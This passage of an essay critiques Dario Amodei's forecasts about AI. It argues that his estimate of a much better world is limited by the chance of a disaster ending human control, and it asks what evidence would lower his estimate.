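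The two forecasts also limit each other. If Amodei thought there was a 20 percent chance of a disaster that permanently ended human control, he could not give his better world more than an 80 percent chance. His argument about biology shows at most how quickly research would go once people had come through safely, and he needs a separate argument that they will. When he writes that "a hugely better world" lies on the other side of a turbulent and inevitable passage, he may mean only that people could reach it. A critic who wants to know whether this is a belief in providence or a forecast should ask him how likely people are to reach that world and what evidence would lower his estimate.
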